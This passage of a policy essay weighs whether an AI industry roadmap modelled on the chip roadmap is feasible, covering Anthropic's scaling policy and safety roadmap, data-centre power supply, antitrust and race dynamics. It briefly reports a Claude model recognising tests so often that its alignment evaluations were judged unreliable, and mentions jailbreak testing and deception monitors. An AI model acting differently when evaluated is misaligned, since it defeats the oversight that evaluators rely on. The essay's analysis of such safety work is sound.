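These objections are strongest against a 15-year roadmap. A roadmap that looked one year ahead, gave ranges instead of single figures, and came out every three months would avoid many of them. Chip makers revised their roadmap every year when a new node took two years, so the technology advanced by about half a node between editions. The time horizon nearly doubles in three months, so even a quarterly AI roadmap would have more to correct in each edition than the chip roadmap did.

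A roadmap entry might use the event that Sarma and colleagues suggest, with the project's length set at two working weeks, or 80 hours. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the three doubling times above give dates between April and September 2027. A company that needs a certain safeguard before then could plan for April, the earliest date, and check each quarter whether the range had moved. The entry would have to specify whose tasks, which setup and what success rate it used. A 50 percent success rate on tidy tasks is a low standard for replacing a worker, but it may be the right one for a security team, since an attacker can try again after a failure.

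However, some work needs more than a year's notice. Gargini thought that chip research took about ten years to reach manufacturers, and a safety method that does not yet exist might easily take three to develop and test. A one-year roadmap would alert the method's developers two years too late. Brundage's suggestion that a plausible order of events can help planners even without dates partly solves this problem. A research group could start now on whatever the later steps will require.

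Pachocki's proposal also works without dates. He wants companies to agree on a level of loss, possibly combined with other measurements, that none of them will pass until they have made a particular advance in monitoring AI. That advance would then be due when models reached the agreed level, whether that took ten months or three years. The companies would first need a way to measure loss that is comparable across their models, which Pachocki acknowledges they do not yet have.

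## Whether AI's unsolved problems can be listed in advance

The 1992 chip roadmap assumed that manufacturers would keep using silicon CMOS, the standard way of building circuits from pairs of opposite transistors. Engineers therefore knew what parts a chip would contain. They could list the unsolved problems by calculating what each part had to do at the target size of 100 nanometres and comparing that with the best materials they had. AI researchers can name many things that today's systems do badly, but they do not agree on the design of the systems they want to build, so they can't break most of these weaknesses down into requirements for each part.

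### Why the list depends on the design

Even the chip planners' worst surprises left most of their list of unsolved problems intact. When engineers extended the old lithography by putting water under the lens, the industry still needed a new gate insulator. But a switch from CMOS to chips that compute with light would have made the insulator irrelevant and created problems that nobody had listed.

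*A Beginner's Guide to Scientific Roadmapping* (Marblestone, 2025) argues that a roadmap to human-level play at Atari games or Go would have been hard to draw up in advance, because nobody knew what a solution would need. It adds that researchers have no "physics" of intelligence comparable to the physics of electromagnetism. The history of Go only partly supports this argument. Programmers had long known that the main difficulty was judging who was ahead in an unfinished game. But AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, judged positions with a type of neural network that researchers had developed to recognise images. A planner in 2005 could have named the problem, but could not have estimated how hard it was or known that work on image recognition would help solve it.

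Researchers also could not tell which problems were separate. In 2015 Brundage reported a common view that subfields such as vision and language were advancing quickly while systems that combined them were not. He gave the example of a customer service job that requires both abilities. Separate programs for understanding language and images would not be enough to automate the job, since someone would still have to join them. A list written then would probably have had separate entries for vision, language and integration, but larger general models have since brought progress on all three together.

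### Weaknesses that researchers agree on

Some weaknesses of current AI, such as unreliability on long tasks, are hard to dispute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) identifies concerns about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents. It also reports consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and what they do dependably in real work.

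A planner can calculate a requirement for reliability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, of such tasks. To finish 90 percent, it must cut its error rate by a factor of ten, to 0.1 percent per step. It could reach the target by making fewer mistakes, or by making as many as before and correcting 90 percent of them in time. Although the target resembles a chip requirement, a funder can't tell from it which of these abilities to work on. Larger general models may also improve both without a special programme.

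Researchers also often name AI's weakness at continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. Convergent Research's *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*, a 2025 public database of missing scientific tools, includes the closely related problem that the knowledge in language models is not cumulative and is hard to update.

Even where people agree that AI models are weak at continual learning, the problems engineers must solve depend on the design. If a model's parameters change as it works, engineers must keep it from losing old skills, and a safety test it passed in March may no longer apply in June. If the model keeps written notes instead, they must help it find the right note at the right time. If it rereads everything it has done, the main obstacle is the cost of computing. Researchers could write a useful list of problems for any one of these designs.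 But nobody has a numerical target for continual learning that every design must meet, as line width was for competing lithography technologies.

### Looking for the missing tool

Marblestone's approach to roadmapping is designed for science, where goals are less settled than in chip making. In 2021 he co-founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up temporary teams to build tools too large for a single laboratory, and he led it until December 2026. According to its paper *A mission control for frontier technology*, Convergent Research asks scientists, "What tool would unblock your entire field?"

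Marblestone begins with a workshop, inviting people who know a field well and are frustrated by its limits, along with newcomers who may question its assumptions. They look for a specific goal that most of them consider valuable but whose feasibility they dispute. Mapping every connection in a mouse's brain for a large but reasonable sum is specific enough to analyse, whereas "Alzheimer's" is too vague.

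The participants then list the possible routes to the goal, including routes that nobody is trying, and work out what limits each one. They ask whether each limit is fundamental or could be removed by a new instrument or dataset. Finally, they compare the bottlenecks by how much later research removing each one would make possible. In 2018, for example, two researchers identified scientists' inability to measure the quantities of proteins in single cells as a bottleneck in biology. Their proposals for making the instruments orders of magnitude faster and more sensitive led to a new organisation to develop the technology.

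The chip planners tried to reach agreement by their final session. Marblestone instead wants a roadmap to include paths that no single participant may fully believe in. This suits AI better, because the 2019 workshops could have listed scaling up language models as one path without persuading a majority that it would work. But somebody would still have had to propose it, and nobody could have calculated its limits as a physicist can for a brain scanner.

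Convergent's own map shows that the method carries over to some problems better than others. One medical entry suggests counting a home diagnostic test as a success if it detects at least three pathogens and is sold over the counter, which anyone could check. One AI entry calls for architectures inspired by the human brain that allow more flexible reasoning and planning, and another calls for AI scientists that answer questions but have no long-term goals. Neither AI entry includes a number or identifies what limits progress, so both fall short of Marblestone's own tests for a technical roadmap.

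The method seems more promising for the equipment around AI models than for the models themselves. Casper and colleagues say, for example, that every area of safety they cover needs secure facilities where outsiders can test a company's models. Engineers could specify what access these facilities must give and what information they must protect, whatever the next model's design.

### Safety agendas without deadlines

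Many lists of open problems in AI safety already exist. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) combined many of them, including research agendas from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI, with comments from more than 100 participants in 11 countries. The 2026 edition, which followed a second meeting with participants from 13 countries, divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once in use, and preparing society for failures. The organisers made the last a separate area in 2026 because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

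Most of the priorities in the 2026 edition lack a test of success. Casper and colleagues ask for "harder" evaluations of a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, for instance, without saying how hard. In one of the clearest entries, on models that anyone can download, they ask for methods to remove dangerous knowledge and tests to confirm that nobody can easily train it back in. A laboratory could run those tests, but it would first have to decide how much retraining the model should withstand.

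Casper and colleagues also say little about the order of the work. Within each area, they pick out the research that experts consider most urgent, but they do not rank it or show which results depend on others. They do sometimes separate unsolved problems from solutions that companies have not adopted, as the chip planners did with colours. For AI-generated child sexual abuse material, they judge the science comparatively mature and see standards and adoption as the main obstacle. A government that funded only new research in that area would leave this obstacle in place.

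Casper and colleagues give rough dates for the threats but none for the solutions. They report a broad expectation that powerful cyber-attack abilities will spread and cause disruption within months, and write that a major biological attack using AI may become possible "within months or years". They do not work back from these dates to show which defences are likely to arrive late. By the definitions used for chips and vans, their document is a research agenda. Leaving out dates for the solutions probably made it easier for more than 100 people to support the same priorities, since they did not have to agree on how soon anyone needs the results.

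### Deadlines tied to capabilities

A company can require a safeguard once models reach a certain capability, so it doesn't have to predict a date. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on such policies, in which a developer states what protections it needs before training or releasing a model with a particular dangerous capability. Anthropic adopted the first one that September. By March 2026, 11 other companies had similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research group GovAI.

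The advantage is that the deadline moves with the technology, as it would under Pachocki's proposed limit on loss. The chip planners' linked requirements moved similarly.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic's policy produced results. He believes that without something like it, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) aimed at chemical and biological weapons. That work required people in many departments to cooperate when they had other priorities, and a public goal made it harder for them to put it off. Karnofsky helped run the policy, so he is not a neutral judge, but he is frank about its failures.

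The approach needs a way to tell when a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of helping weapon makers was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Models can also recognise when they are being tested. According to Casper and colleagues, a Claude 4.6 model did this so often that the evaluation group Apollo Research concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

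The threshold for automating AI research has been even harder to define. One earlier version was set at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than the company would like. Anthropic replaced the threshold later that month, then revised the new one in April and July.

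The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets two alternative conditions. Either models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress. In the policy's example, three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a year. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a factor of 81. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that a large speedup from AI would not count if other factors slowed research equally. Measuring what progress would have been without AI is much harder than following this arithmetic.

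A capability threshold also does not determine what the safeguard should be. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed specific controls for some future levels of capability. The company now considers such lists "overly rigid" and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. This allows developers to use methods that nobody has invented yet. But Anthropic concedes that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly, and suggests that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

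Even if a capability level sets the deadline for a safeguard, developers still need a forecast to plan the research, because the research takes time. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to develop and must be ready before models reach a time horizon of 2,000 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold in those two years. Work on the safeguard would therefore have to start when the horizon was about 20 hours, a level that the best public models had already passed by November 2026.

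If the safeguard is late, the developer must wait or go ahead without it. Anthropic's old policy implied that the company would wait. Karnofsky writes that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He thought Anthropic could not protect its models from state-backed attackers by then unless it paused development or restricted its products so severely that the effect would be similar. He also felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions.

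In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied commitment to pause. Williams and Freund think this makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but on balance they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

The same revision required Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals, target dates and a record of changes. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments. Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's other "commitments" are not really binding either.

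Karnofsky explains that staff chose the goals by asking who would have to do the work and whether those people thought it was possible. He compares this to running five kilometres, where people run faster when they try to beat their own record than when they try to beat the world record. Choosing goals this way reverses the usual method of working back from a need. It may get more work done, but it leaves out the problems that nobody knows how to solve.

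Anthropic gives part of that information elsewhere in its policy, in a table that compares its own plans with what it thinks the whole industry would need. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate research, developers would probably need security roughly equal to RAND's Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop states from stealing a model. For its own part, Anthropic promises exploratory projects on extreme security. A reader can find an unsolved problem by comparing the two columns, much as readers of the chip roadmap could by looking for red entries, but the table does not give a year for solving it.

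The table below lists six of the roadmap's former goals, from Anthropic's *Previous goals*.

| Goal | First target date | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| Launch ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects started |
| Plan an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
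| Prototype a way to trace outputs to a specific model | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal had the clearest test. Anthropic compared an automated system with the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses in its defences against biological misuse. The 24 comparisons covered eight questions on each of three generations of defences. The system won 23 and tied one, and took a day or two, while the outside testers had taken weeks or months. Anthropic had set the test in February, before it knew the result, but it also chose the questions and judged the outcome.

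The goal on Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, was harder to assess. In February the company had high confidence in the parts that did not depend on interpretability and moderate confidence in those that did. By October interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, but the company had tested its arguments for the models' alignment less extensively than intended. It also stopped routine checks of a sample of its training data because they had found nothing that its existing reviews missed. The data may have been fine, or both kinds of check may have missed the same problems. Anthropic retired the goal and said it was still considering which goals would be most effective for alignment.

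Anthropic largely evaluates itself. Its policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months that covers missed goals and changes to the roadmap. But outsiders must review a report only if it covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated research and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether they worked. Williams and Freund describe the arrangement as Anthropic "grading its own homework". Still, they value the roadmap because it makes the company's near-term plans specific enough for outsiders to follow.

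On 19 October Anthropic had five goals with target dates. Two were policy proposals, and the others covered general security, automatic investigation of attacks, and monitoring of its internal AI development. The monitoring was meant to catch misbehaving models as well as people, but no dated goal covered making the models trustworthy. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and still expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits by then. The general security work is due in July 2027, which could be months after AI can do that research.

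The security and alignment goals differ roughly as one would expect from the chip roadmap. Security engineers know what a data centre and a network contain, so they can list the weak points and schedule repairs. Alignment researchers have no comparable account of what a trustworthy model contains.

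## Who would use an AI roadmap, and who could write it

Writing a joint roadmap takes experts' time and reveals some of their companies' plans, so it is worthwhile only if its readers can't get the same information more easily. Suppliers, governments, safety researchers and the public could use advance notice of where AI is going. An independent forecast could give them much of this, but only the AI companies know some of what they need.

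### From a computing target to a turbine order

Suppliers have the strongest case for a roadmap, because they can turn a target for training compute into orders and building dates. Suppose an AI company's largest training run in January 2027 uses all of a 1-gigawatt data centre, and the company wants a run with 16 times the compute in January 2031. That target is cautious, because it requires compute to double each year, while the largest runs have been growing about fourfold a year. If the amount of calculation chips do per unit of electricity grows by 40% a year, it will be 3.8 times as high after four years (1.4⁴). A run of the same length would then need 16 / 3.8, or 4.2, gigawatts.

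That is close to the forecasts cited in Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, which predicted that large training runs would need 5 gigawatts within five years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, so the site would cost about $125 billion.

The company works back from January 2031 to find out when to order everything. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years. If the company generates its own electricity from gas, it also needs turbines. The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* reports waits of more than five years for large turbines and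 18 to 36 months for small ones. The table allows six months to install the turbines and chips, and three years to build and start up a new chip or memory factory.

| What the run needs | Time from order or start of work | Latest date to begin |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre, built quickly | 2 years | January 2029 |
| Data centre, built slowly | 3.6 years | June 2027 |
| Chips and memory from new factories | 3 years, plus 6 months | July 2027 |
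| Small gas turbines | 18 to 36 months, plus 6 months | July 2027 to January 2029 |
| Large gas turbines | 5 years, plus 6 months | July 2025 |

The deadline for ordering large turbines passed 17 months ago. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported in July that GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. The company in the example could still buy small turbines, buy someone else's place in the queue, take power from the grid or split the run between several sites.

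Chips, memory and power are complementary technologies, so a delay in one is expensive. Epoch AI's figures imply that computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of a data centre's cost, or about $85 billion in this case. If the power comes a year late, that hardware stands idle. Since a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, the company could by then have bought the same capacity for about $57 billion.

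The size of the turbine order also depends on how quickly chip makers improve their chips. If chips improve by a factor of only 1.2 a year, the run needs 7.7 gigawatts instead of 4.2. A power company that knew the computing target but not the chip makers' plans might build little more than half the capacity the run needs.

If the company had aimed for fourfold growth every year, it would need 256 times the compute, 67 gigawatts of power and $2 trillion. For comparison, customers around the world ordered about 103 gigawatts of gas turbines in 2025. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow partly because larger projects require building new data centres and chip factories, which takes longer than renting existing computers.

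### What contracts already tell suppliers

AI companies and data centre developers can tell a turbine maker what they want by placing an order, so they don't need a roadmap for that. GE Vernova's backlog of 116 gigawatts is better evidence of demand than any published target, because customers have committed money to it. Suppliers would have good reason to doubt a target, since AI companies could publish one without spending anything and would benefit from lower prices if suppliers built too many factories.

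Much of the rest is public. Nvidia announces its chips years ahead, and Epoch AI tracks data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch expects the first phase of Hyperion, a very large site Meta is building, to open around January 2028.

But contracts leave two gaps, the first of which is double counting. Suppose three developers are competing to build a 1-gigawatt site for the same AI company, and each reserves turbines. The manufacturer sees demand for 3 gigawatts, but 2 of those will disappear when the AI company chooses a developer. Only the AI company knows that all three reservations are for the same project.

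The other gap is further down the supply chain. Javier Cavada of Mitsubishi Power told S&P Global that the bottleneck was the capacity of the whole supply chain, rather than demand or capital. Turbines need precision castings and heat-resistant alloys containing metals such as rhenium and hafnium. A foundry that casts turbine blades has no contract with an AI company. It sees only the turbine makers' orders and has to guess whether they will last long enough to pay for a new furnace. It has reason to be cautious, because turbine orders collapsed after a boom around 2000.

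A neutral organisation could fill both gaps by asking each AI company, in confidence, how much power it expects to need in each year, and publishing the total. The companies would have to cooperate, but not agree on a target.

### Governments can often use a forecast

The European Union's AI Act shows how useful advance notice could be to lawmakers. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models. Those rules began to apply in August 2025. A good forecast in 2021 could have let the drafters include such models from the start. The field's own joint roadmap from 2019 would not have helped, because it forecast that AI would not hold conversations like ChatGPT's until 2034.

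Forecasts can also change which preparations make sense. If powerful cyberattack tools are likely to spread within a year, a new three-year degree will not produce defenders in time, and a government would do better to retrain the staff it has.

Sarma and colleagues argue that governments can do this kind of planning without agreement among experts. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan while disagreeing about how likely it is. They also suggest basing each policy on its own evidence. Help for workers can respond to job losses as they appear, while security measures should depend on what models can do. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how the outcome would change if the government acted differently. None of this requires AI companies to write anything together.

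The exception is information about how much AI research AI systems do themselves, which Sarma and colleagues consider the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability. The companies can measure this more reliably than any outside forecaster, but each may be reluctant to publish alone, for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators. Their figures would also be hard to compare. OpenAI counts how many workdays its agents put in for each human workday, while another company might count the share of code that AI writes. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies may need to agree on basic measurements, through voluntary commitments or a government-led arrangement. A roadmap would be a natural place to publish the results.

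### Safety researchers and the public

A safety researcher choosing a three-year project needs to know something about the models that will exist when it ends. Suppose a team builds a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. If companies expect their next models to reason without readable text, the team should work on something else. Trends in benchmark scores won't reveal this change, because it depends on design decisions that companies have not announced.

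One objection is that companies would be giving the same information to their competitors. They could disclose it privately to selected researchers, but that would leave out most of the field. A published roadmap could instead state a need without describing the design, for example by giving the year from which monitors must work without readable reasoning, though rivals would still learn something from it. Forecasts of capability are usually enough to order the problems by urgency, but only the companies can warn of a change in design ahead of time.

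The public's need is broader. People choosing a degree or voting on AI policy hear very different predictions, and some of the government's plans are secret. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, described an August White House meeting where officials and leading AI companies discussed a framework for the most capable models. The government did not publish the framework, and smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president in September to release it.

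A joint roadmap would give the public one account to discuss, but that account may be misleading. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. If AI companies reached agreement by extending a trend, as the chip planners did, readers would see a single date and not the disagreement behind it. The companies also raise money on the strength of their predictions. Several independent forecasts with published track records would serve the public better than an agreed document, and governments could release their own plans without waiting for either.

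### A few companies that work in-house

The chip roadmap had hundreds of authors because chip makers depended on hundreds of outside firms. Even that roadmap did not cover all of them. Fisher (2006) compared four electronics roadmaps in *Technology roadmapping and the supply chain* and found that each served a different part of the supply chain and complemented the others.

In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Each of these companies designs its models, writes its training software and does much of its testing itself. A chip maker in the 1990s had to tell a resist maker what it would need in three years, because it couldn't make the resist itself. An AI company that finds a better way to train a model can usually adopt it without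 any supplier having to change its product. AI companies may also come to depend less on the suppliers they still need. Google designs its own AI chips, and Nolan reports that Anthropic has been hiring a team to do the same.

Chip makers could share their needs for future equipment because all of them would be able to buy it. But a better training method can win customers directly, so research on training methods is rarely pre-competitive. A Justice Department report quotes the computer scientist Percy Liang, who described the largest models as an important technology that researchers do not understand and that developers guard closely.

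Having so few companies also makes their secrets harder to protect. If five companies contribute to a published total of planned power, each can subtract its own figure and learn the total for the other four. With 50 companies, the remainder would reveal little about any one of them. A roadmap's editors could publish wide ranges instead, but these would be less useful to the foundry.

The physical supply chain has more specialised firms, though some stages are highly concentrated. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC has a near monopoly on advanced chips and that the Dutch company ASML has an even stronger hold on extreme ultraviolet lithography. An AI company or chip designer can negotiate with them directly. A shared timetable would help more in areas with many small suppliers, such as castings, cooling and electrical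 equipment.

### What antitrust law allows

American law bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output, and judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify for the protection Congress created for joint research in 1984. But the 1984 law excludes agreements that restrict output, which could include an agreement to delay a model.

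Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says that companies can probably exchange technical information about attacks on their models and weaknesses in them, as they already do in cybersecurity, but that discussing capabilities, release timing and investment in training carries more antitrust risk. A roadmap entry that gave a capability, a year and the compute required could touch on all three.

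Careful wording would reduce the risk. "By June 2028, developers will need a way to detect tampering by agents" states a need and leaves each company free to choose when it releases its models, whereas "No company will train a model above this level before June 2028" limits what every company can make. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, similarly says that a court would view an agreement to slow down together very differently from joint investment in safety research by companies that set their own timelines.

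Companies still have reason to be nervous. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Six days later, subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against the four companies. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges an agreement to slow AI and cites Amodei's public call for coordinated pacing.

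Federal officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining one with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, said existing law left room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any company with a concern. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026) notes that they began consulting on new ones in February. New guidelines would make companies more confident, but they would not stop private lawsuits.

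Companies could lower the risk further by each giving its own estimates to an independent editor, who would publish a range, instead of negotiating the entries with one another. They would miss the arguments over one another's drafts, from which the chip planners learned a lot. But the editor would not have to produce a consensus and could show where the companies disagreed.

### Possible hosts

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit set up by AI companies, already has some of the legal and technical arrangements that an editor would need. In 2025 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under a March 2025 agreement, the companies confidentially share information about weaknesses in models, threats from attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and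 improved safety procedures, and that the Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that very few details of how the sharing works are public.

The Forum could extend its list of dangerous capabilities by adding when members expect each one to emerge and what defence against it is missing. The Forum also wants to inform people outside the industry. Its director, Meserole (2026), testified in June that he joined because he expected a need for trusted channels from industry to the public and policymakers. But members would be describing risks from their own products, so the extended list would need an outside editor or reviewers.

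Government institutes are more independent and can see things that academics can't. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. Early access would help the centre check a roadmap's claims about current abilities, but the centre would have to ask separately for the companies' plans for 2028. A government author would also have to publish more than the US government has recently been willing to.

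The newest possible venue for a roadmap is the White House accord that President Trump presented on 29 September 2026, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They could use these meetings to agree on a common measure of automated research, which would be a modest first step towards a roadmap.

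The accord and the Forum are missing different companies. The Forum's 2025 members did not include Nvidia or xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting, but neither company signed the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A roadmap for power would need Microsoft and Amazon, because they operate many of the data centres that run other companies' models. It would also need the makers of memory and turbines, who belong to neither group.

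A more promising model for the supply chain is Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Innovating the Gas Turbine Supply Chain Workshop*, which brought together about 70 people in Tennessee for two days in the spring of 2026. Four turbine makers (GE Vernova, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Siemens Energy and Solar Turbines) helped organise it. Participants identified shortages of metals, castings and skilled workers, and discussed remedies such as recycling and 3D-printed parts. As at the 1992 chip workshop, rivals met to discuss problems they shared. A similar meeting could start from the AI companies' combined demand for power and work out, year by year, what each kind of supplier would have to deliver, without needing to discuss how anyone trains a model.

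Academics and non-profits can write a roadmap without anyone's permission, but they can't see unreleased models or the experiments behind them. The 2019 roadmap had this problem even though universities were closer to the leading research then than they are now. Outsiders do better with questions that depend on physics and public data. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes choosing a technology, such as molecular manufacturing, stating what AI systems are assumed to be able to do, and estimating how long those systems would need to develop it. This could help governments decide which inventions to prepare for after AI automates research, although it would not show when research will be automated.

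### Rivalry with China

When the chip roadmap became international, its new members competed with the American firms, but their governments were on good terms with Washington. An international AI roadmap without China would omit one of the two leading countries in the field, but including China would mean asking American companies to reveal their plans for computing power to a country that Washington is trying to keep from buying the best chips.

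The companies have become more guarded too. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese groups from copying their models. These companies are unlikely to publish the methods they plan to try next.

Politics makes an official version even less likely. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the American position as a rejection of global governance of AI. Amodei's proposal for pacing ends with coordination that includes non-democratic governments, which he considers the hardest step because it would require inspections and a way to verify compliance. A roadmap would be easier, since nobody has to verify a list of needs. But if it included dates for each country's computing power or capabilities, each side would have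 reasons to mislead the other, either by hiding a lead or by exaggerating one to discourage its rival.

Safety problems are a more realistic subject. Chinese and American researchers both contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus, and they could go further by tying each of its priorities to a level of capability. For example, a test for whether a model can copy itself to another computer should be ready before any model can work unsupervised for a week. Neither country would have to reveal when it expected to reach that level.

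## Whether an AI roadmap would speed up a race or narrow research

Chip buyers welcomed a faster pace because it made chips cheaper. In AI, a faster pace could leave less time to make powerful systems safe, so a roadmap that worked as well as the chip makers' might do harm. It might also shift money from other research approaches to the ones its authors agreed on.

### A date to beat

One argument is that a roadmap would speed up a race because each company would expect its rivals to meet the published dates and would be unwilling to finish later. Companies would invest to meet those dates, and none could slow down alone without losing its place. Safety research would then have less time before the systems arrive.

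AI companies already make predictions that could speed up a race, without a joint roadmap. OpenAI has published March 2028 as its date for an automated researcher. Early in 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that world-transforming AI could be two years away and that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, describes companies that respond to a rival's announcement with a quick release, often cutting short their safety evaluations to do it. A joint date would matter mainly to people who had dismissed such predictions as salesmanship. A government that believed five companies more than one might fund a competitor of its own.

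As for the second step, companies have been increasing their training compute about fourfold a year without a shared plan, but a roadmap could help suppliers keep up with them. The economist Li Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a rough idea of the effect. It follows three companies through a "takeoff" from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months if compute doubles every six months. If better-coordinated suppliers let compute double every five months, Gan's equations give just under 17 months, so safety researchers would lose about five weeks.

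People inside the companies agree with the third step. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

Gan's model shows why one company's restraint achieves little. Each of three companies decides what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Finishing first improves a company's chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three, so each bears only part of the danger it adds. When all three race, they spend half their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one company nearly stops this research, its rivals cut their share only to 35 percent, and the chance falls to 57 percent.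 If a rule makes all three cut back as much, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose that speed. But the reasoning does not depend on the exact numbers. Publishing a date would not change the prize or how the companies share the danger, so in this model a roadmap would affect the pace only through the supply of compute.

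The fourth step partly depends on what companies do when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. Dated milestones would show which company was behind, although benchmark scores and product releases already do so every few weeks.

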